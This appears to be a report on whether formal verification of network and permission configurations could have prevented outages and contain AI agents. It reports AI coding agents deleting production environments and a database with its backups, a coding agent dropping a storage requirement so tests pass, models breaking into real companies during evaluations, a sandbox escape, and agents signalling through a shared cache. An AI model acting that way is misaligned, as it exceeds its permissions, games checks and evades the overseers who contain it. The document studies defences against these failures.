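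for every distribution router r: routes that r passes from BGP into OSPF ⊆ approved routes

Batfish could have checked this before the change if the operators had given it realistic BGP announcements. With only a few test routes, deleting the filter in its model would have released only those few.

A much simpler check, searching the configuration files for missing limits on routing data, could also have helped. Xona Partners found that the core routers had no limit on how much routing data they would accept, and that such a limit could have prevented the failure.

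Rogers originally rated the upgrade as high risk. The outage occurred in the sixth of its seven phases, and by then an algorithm that took account of earlier successes had reduced the rating to low. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people. A gate that runs the same checks on every change, regardless of earlier successes, avoids this particular mistake.

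Verification might also have shortened the outage. Engineers normally reached the routers through a management network that depended on the core network, so they lost remote access when the core failed, and they took about 14 hours to identify the cause. A check of the lower-bound property that engineers can reach every router even when the core is down would have failed before anyone deleted the filter.

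### Records that crashed the programs reading them

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 began with a change to a policy. In a report quoted by Willison (2025), Google traced the fault to Service Control, a program that checks customers' requests against policies. On 29 May, Google had added code for an extra check on quotas, which limit how much of a service a customer can use. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release because no existing policy triggered it.

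Two weeks later, someone added a policy record with blank fields. Google's database copied the record around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region when its new code tried to use the missing data, and it crashed again each time it restarted.

Checking reachability or permission properties would not have caught this failure. Zelkova and similar tools analyze what a policy means, and their results hold only if the program reading the policy works. A validator that rejected incomplete records, as Cedar's validator rejects policies that don't fit their schema, could have stopped the record if Google had declared the missing fields as required. Proving that Service Control handles every possible record would be a separate software verification task, like the one AWS undertook for its authorization engine.

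According to Google's own report, a copy of which Ventrata (2025) published on its status page, a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, a test copy of the system. A feature flag is a more ordinary safeguard, a switch for turning on new code gradually.

Cloudflare, whose network passes web traffic between sites and their visitors, had a similar failure five months later. This one began with a permission change, so it is a better test of the tools. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes the chain of events:

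1. Some database users already had implicit access to a set of underlying tables. Cloudflare made this access explicit, which also let the users see descriptions of the tables.
2. A program regularly asked the database for a list of columns but didn't specify which set of tables it meant. It now received the columns of the underlying tables as well, which looked like duplicates.
3. The program used the list to build a file of features for a machine-learning model that identifies bots. The file grew to more than 200 features, although the model normally used about 60.
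4. Cloudflare's proxies, the programs that pass on the web traffic, had a limit of 200 features. They crashed when they read the larger file.

The change took effect at 11:05, and the first errors reached customers at 11:28. The fault was hard to diagnose because the network kept recovering and failing again. The program built a new file every five minutes, and only some parts of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. Engineers first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

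A comparison like Zelkova's would not have prevented the outage. If the model of the database included implicit access, the check would pass, because the new permissions would allow no new access to the tables. If the model included only explicit permissions, the check would fail, but it would report the access the engineers meant to grant. The engineers would have had no reason to withdraw the change, because the comparison does not cover a program that counts columns.

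The proxies checked the file's size, but they crashed because their code could not handle a file that failed the check. A gate would have avoided the crash by keeping the previous file in use, but Cloudflare would have had to apply the gate to a file that a program produced every few minutes, not just to engineers' changes. Prince's list of remedies includes treating Cloudflare's own configuration files as cautiously as files from users.

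Customers' proxies that still ran an older version stayed reachable and did not crash, but they wrongly gave all traffic a bot score of zero. As a result, sites that blocked bots turned away real visitors.

### Agents with permission to delete

An AI agent was involved in an outage at AWS in December 2025, but accounts differ on whether it was to blame. According to The Standard's summary of a Financial Times report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours.

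Amazon disputes this. It attributes the outage to a person's mistake in setting up a role, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim of a second such event. In statements quoted by The Decoder, the company called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon's post does not describe what Kiro did.

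The dispute over blame makes little difference to the question of whether a check would have helped. If the role gave more access than it should have, an upper-bound property on permissions would have exposed the problem:

for every developer's role p and production system r: the policies don't allow p to delete r

Zelkova and AWS's custom policy checks can test properties of this kind. Such a check would have applied equally to the agent and the engineer if both acted through the same role. Amazon has not said whether it had run one on this role. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

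A gate that checked only the planned result could have missed the problem. If Kiro meant to rebuild the environment exactly as before, the final snapshot would have satisfied the same properties as the first, and the damage would have come from the unsafe state in between.

The PocketOS incident shows that even a correct rule about permissions may not be enough to protect backups. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working on a routine task in staging deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to Railway deleted both the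 database and its backups.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that Crane blamed the systems around the agent more than the agent itself. Railway did not ask for confirmation before deleting a storage volume, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The tokens that programs used to identify themselves to Railway also had broad permissions, so an agent working in staging could change production.

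No network check would have helped, because the agent needed to reach Railway to do its work. A permission check could have revealed that a token available in staging could be used to delete production data. To fix this, PocketOS would have had to use a token with narrower permissions or keep the broad one away from the agent.

The company might also have required that no single principal could delete both the live data and the backups:

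for every principal p: ¬(p can delete the data ∧ p can delete the backups)

A verifier could wrongly report that this property holds. Suppose a token has permission to delete volumes but no separate permission to delete backups. The token appears to satisfy the property unless the model includes the fact that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. The model has to describe what each action does, as well as who may perform it.

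Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. A news report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the story ended happily, thanks to Railway.

### Test environments that could reach the internet

The clearest case for these tools comes from AI developers' own test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In each test, the model's task was to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environments with it, had noticed.

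Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this caused harm. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

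Whether the test machines could reach the internet is a standard reachability question. For a test environment, the property is

for every test machine m and packet header h: the network does not deliver h from m to the internet

Tiros can check such a property for virtual networks on AWS and list any open path.

Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet paths before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic doesn't mention formal verification, so the claim that a verifier would have found the path is an inference. That inference assumes the verifier had a model of the test environment and a complete snapshot. The earliest incidents occurred in April 2026, and Anthropic found them in late July, so a check before each test could have prevented months of exposure.

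The incident that prompted Anthropic's review would be harder for the checks to stop. OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic contrasts this with its own incidents, in which the path was already open. A reachability proof assumes that each component follows its rules, so it would not normally cover a component that breaks them after an attack.

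A stricter check that follows chains of connections, like the Tiros rule for SSH, can cover some of these cases. It would report a path if a test machine could reach a second machine with internet access, even if no packet could travel directly from the test machine to the internet. Anthropic's post doesn't describe the vulnerable component's connections, so we can't tell whether the stricter check would have helped OpenAI.

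Permitted services can also carry unintended traffic, so a proof that a test machine can reach only approved services is weaker than a proof that it can reach nothing outside.

### The incidents compared

All the verdicts in this table are inferences from the published accounts, except where a source is named.

| Incident | Property that would apply | Caught? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Every data centre can reach the others | Yes, if the gate had computed the command's effect (inference) | The command disconnected every data centre, but a bug defeated Facebook's own check |
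| Rogers, July 2022 | Customers can reach the internet | Probably not (inference) | The added routes overloaded the routers, and the model has no memory limits |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Only approved routes pass from BGP into OSPF | Yes, with realistic BGP announcements (inference) | Deleting the filter let the full BGP tables through |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | No reachability or permission property | No (inference) | Blank fields crashed the program that read the policy |
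| Cloudflare, November 2025 | The change allows no new access | No (inference) | The check would have passed or reported only the access that engineers intended |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Developers' roles can't delete production systems | Yes, if the role was too broad, as Amazon says (inference) | The excess access would have been visible in the policies |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Tokens available in staging can't delete production data | Yes, if the model covered Railway's tokens (inference) | The token worked in both environments |
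| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | No packet from a test machine reaches the internet | Yes. Anthropic says validating the paths would have helped, but the use of a verifier is an inference | The path was already open |
| OpenAI's test, disclosed July 2026 | No packet from a test machine reaches the internet | Probably not (inference) | The models exploited an unknown vulnerability |

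## Do these tools show that AI agents can be bounded by proof?

Configuration verifiers show that a proof can limit how an agent changes reachability and permissions, as long as the verifier's model of the infrastructure is accurate and every change is checked before it is applied. Some researchers want to use proofs to limit the harm that AI systems do in general, but others think this is hopeless outside software. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the world a proof would have to describe.

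### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of AI systems above some level of risk or capability should have to guarantee that the systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Such a guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification in the model. In simplified notation, with W for the world model and S for the specification, the strongest guarantee is a proof that

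for every input x: S(W(system, x))

A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability that S fails.

Their main argument is that tests can't give this kind of assurance. Testers may miss a dangerous input that an attacker later finds, and an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only then. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to early bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

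The guarantee covers the AI agent together with the hardware and software around it. Developers could therefore use an agent they don't fully understand if another component stopped every action that the verifier had not shown to be safe. A verification gate does this for configuration changes:

| Part | In the proposal | In a configuration check |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How the AI system affects the world | The snapshot, plus a model of how devices and services apply it |
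| Safety specification | Which effects are acceptable | Upper-bound and lower-bound properties |
| Verifier | Certifies that the system meets the specification | Batfish, Zelkova, Tiros or a similar tool |

The world model is unusually easy to build here because routers and access services follow written settings. A verifier can take much of its model directly from the configuration files, which have no equivalent for a system such as a human cell. Its developers still have to work out how each device interprets the settings, but they can test this on real equipment.

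The proposal also requires the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of including too many. To check the example company's rule that no internet traffic reaches the database, the model only needs to cover the packets that could arrive there. A rule that the agent must not damage the business would require it to also cover deleted records, overloaded links and customers who leave.

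### What AWS claims for agents

AWS already has a version of this idea in preview. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the service, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against approved policies. Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts the policies from materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier calls. Automated reasoning checks the policies for conflicting rules and for paths to resources the agent shouldn't reach.

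According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Greenlight also examines combinations of tool calls and returns a counterexample if a combination breaks a rule. In principle, this could catch an agent that splits a large refund into small ones, but only if someone has written a rule about the total.

AWS keeps the policies outside the agent because an attacker can subvert the agent's reasoning. In VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore*, Richardson of AWS cites poisoned data and prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the agent misleading instructions. Bice, also of AWS, compares the policies to the rules of chess, which determine how a piece can move regardless of any instructions. NVIDIA is exploring a similar approach. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control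 AI agents* (Watson, 2026) uses AWS's earlier proofs about access policies as a starting point for reasoning about permission changes in long-running agents.

Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, makes the strongest claims. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he says an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one (0.999^1000 is about 37%). He says Greenlight's proofs mean that agents never break their specified rules, so organisations can confidently run them autonomously.

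But the 35% figure counts every error, and Greenlight can block only errors that break a rule. If half of the agent's errors break a rule, and the agent corrects each one after Greenlight blocks the call, the error rate falls to 0.05%. The probability of a faultless run then rises to 0.9995^1000, or about 61%. In the other 39% of runs, the agent makes at least one error that the rules permit.

Garman also says that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". This can be true of a formal rule, but a language model may have misinterpreted the requirement when it drafted the rule, as happened with some of AutoCedar's plans.

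Bice is more cautious. He says the proof holds only for the rules an organisation has specified and the system it has modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. He gives the example of a rule that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. A model can track whether every passenger has a seat on a later flight, but a storm can still strand a passenger who has one.

### Which objections apply to configurations?

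Critics of guaranteed safety are usually discussing harder systems than routers. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, argues that a proof involving biology would need the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and a model of the body would also have to include quantum chemistry. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about its starting state, such as the condition of a particular person's cells. Someone would also have to define "harm" precisely enough for a verifier to check.

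Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues on theoretical grounds that complete control of highly capable AI is unattainable, partly because of limits on what anyone can compute or verify. It defines complete control as being able to predict everything the system does and ensure that it meets every safety requirement.

These objections don't apply equally to everything an agent can affect. The ratings below are inferences from the evidence in the earlier sections:

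| Objection | Configurations | Services that run on them | Physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't be accurate enough | Weak for ACLs and access policies, stronger for routing | Weaker for code, strong for overloads and hardware faults | Strong |
| Nobody can record the starting state | Weak, although a snapshot may be incomplete | Moderate, because stored data changes constantly | Strong |
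| Nobody can specify the harm | Weak for forbidden access, strong for misuse of permitted access | Moderate | Strong |
| Nobody can predict the AI system | Weak, because the gate checks each change | Weak, if a proof about the code covers every input | Strong, if the system can act without passing a gate |

Haider's conclusion does not rule out a working gate. Such a gate offers much less than complete control, but it may be enough to keep the database unreachable from the internet.

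Another objection is that nobody can be sure a proof about a machine describes the one in front of them, which may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. For configurations, a program can compare the live settings with the snapshot that the verifier checked, but this doesn't reveal a defect in the router itself. A customer without access to the provider's settings also has to trust the provider's claim that the two match.

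Supporters of formal verification reply that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can build systems that are easy to verify. AWS built its authorization engine this way, but a company that buys its routers can apply this approach only to its network layout and router settings.

### How much harm passes through configurations?

People who accept the proofs may still disagree about how much protection they provide. That depends on how much of an agent's damage comes from opening new access, which a gate can stop, and how much comes from misusing access it already has.

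Proofs are beginning to cover more of the code that runs on these networks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a team of people and AI agents proved that the compiled encryption code behind the messaging app Signal matches its specification. The agents wrote a formal model of the processor's instructions and of how Linux runs a program, then generated 5.3 million lines of proof to check each instruction in the code. They flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. A comparable proof for a C compiler had taken six years.

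These proofs could prevent some failures that no configuration check would catch, such as the 2025 crash of Google's Service Control. They don't help when an agent misuses software that works correctly.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also broadly supports using AI to write verified software but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. One reason it gives is that developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those who built generally capable AI. This reason doesn't count against a gate, because the company can still use the most capable agent it can get, although the gate will slow changes and refuse some of them.

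### Can people list the properties in advance?

As proofs take less effort to produce, choosing what to prove matters more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with all three, but Rela and AutoCedar provide independent evidence for their argument.

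A missing property can be very basic. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result was useless but passed every test, because no test checked that the database kept its data, a requirement any engineer would have agreed on.

The optimistic view is that people can write down such basic requirements once and reuse them. Lorica's example in the same article is lean-zip, a data compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. Every compression program should satisfy this property, so nobody has to discover it through an accident.

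Requirements specific to one company are harder to find. Greenlight tries to infer them, including rules that nobody has written down, from business data and the agent's past behaviour. It also shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. This may catch a rule that is too strict, but past records can't show that a rule is missing if the agent has never done the damage the rule should prevent.

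Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that what people specify often differs from what they intend. They suggest using several specifications or a range of possible ones. This helps if one specification includes a requirement that another omits, but not if they all omit it.

### Does a partial guarantee lead to more delegation?

Sceptics also worry that a proof about some kinds of harm will lead operators to give agents more power in areas the proof does not cover. AWS does intend companies to delegate more to agents. An Amazon post says, "The more trust you have, the more work you hand off to them." In Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026), AWS's marketing director, Julia White, says that uncertainty about agents has led companies to keep people reviewing and approving work they had meant to automate. Bice wants people to supervise agents whose main limits have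 been proved, instead of approving each step.

An invented example shows how this could backfire. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmful changes a year, and 600 of them would break a property that the gate checks. Human reviewers catch half of all harmful changes, whatever their kind:

| Setup | Harmful changes that get through |
|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 500 |
| Gate and reviewers | 200 |
| Gate alone | 400 |
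| Gate alone, with three times as much work for the agent | 1,200 |

Replacing the reviewers with the gate reduces the damage at first. But if the company then triples the agent's work, more harmful changes get through than before it had the gate. The company also gets three times as much useful work, so it might reasonably accept the extra damage, but it would be wrong to believe that the proof had ruled that damage out.

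AWS's marketing could encourage the belief that proof can bound AI agents. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes the company's claim that agents with Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". AWS's wider strategy is less absolute, since "Bound" is one of its four parts, alongside "Scope", "Know" and "Observe", according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*.

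These statements show what AWS wants its customers to do, but not how customers respond to a proof. The closest real case is the Rogers outage. The change that caused it got less scrutiny because earlier phases had succeeded. That confidence came from past success rather than a proof, but it reduced scrutiny in the way sceptics fear a proof would.

Operators can reduce this risk by letting an agent act alone only where the properties cover the likely damage. GeekWire's *Amazon unveils new AI agents* describes a security agent, AWS Continuum, that starts under supervision and can act alone only in the categories of work its customer has approved. The example company could similarly let its agent edit firewall rules without supervision but require a person's approval before it deletes data.

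### Safety cases for containment

AI developers face the same problem when they try to keep a model inside its training environment. Some now propose to justify their precautions with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can include proofs, as well as test results and operating procedures.

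OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

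OpenAI's guidelines for training models more safely cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For containment, OpenAI recommends having frontier models try to break out of the sandbox and its surrounding infrastructure so that engineers can close the gaps. It also recommends red-teaming every service that a model could touch during training. The article mentions no formal checks. The guidelines don't apply to deployed agents, such as one that runs a company's network.

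OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters that cut the whole training cluster off from the internet. It concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Configuration still matters, since IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training gained limited internet access in September through a DNS configuration flaw.

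OpenAI's latest proposal would require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

A configuration proof could support one narrow claim in a containment case, that the network delivers no packet from the training cluster to the internet. Red-teaming can't establish this, because it tries only some packets. The proof assumes that every device follows its rules, which red-teaming can test.

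OpenAI's red teams also check whether agents can communicate with others they should be isolated from. A verifier could prove that no packet travels directly between two such agents. But if both can write to a shared cache, they can leave messages for each other there, using only connections the network is supposed to allow.
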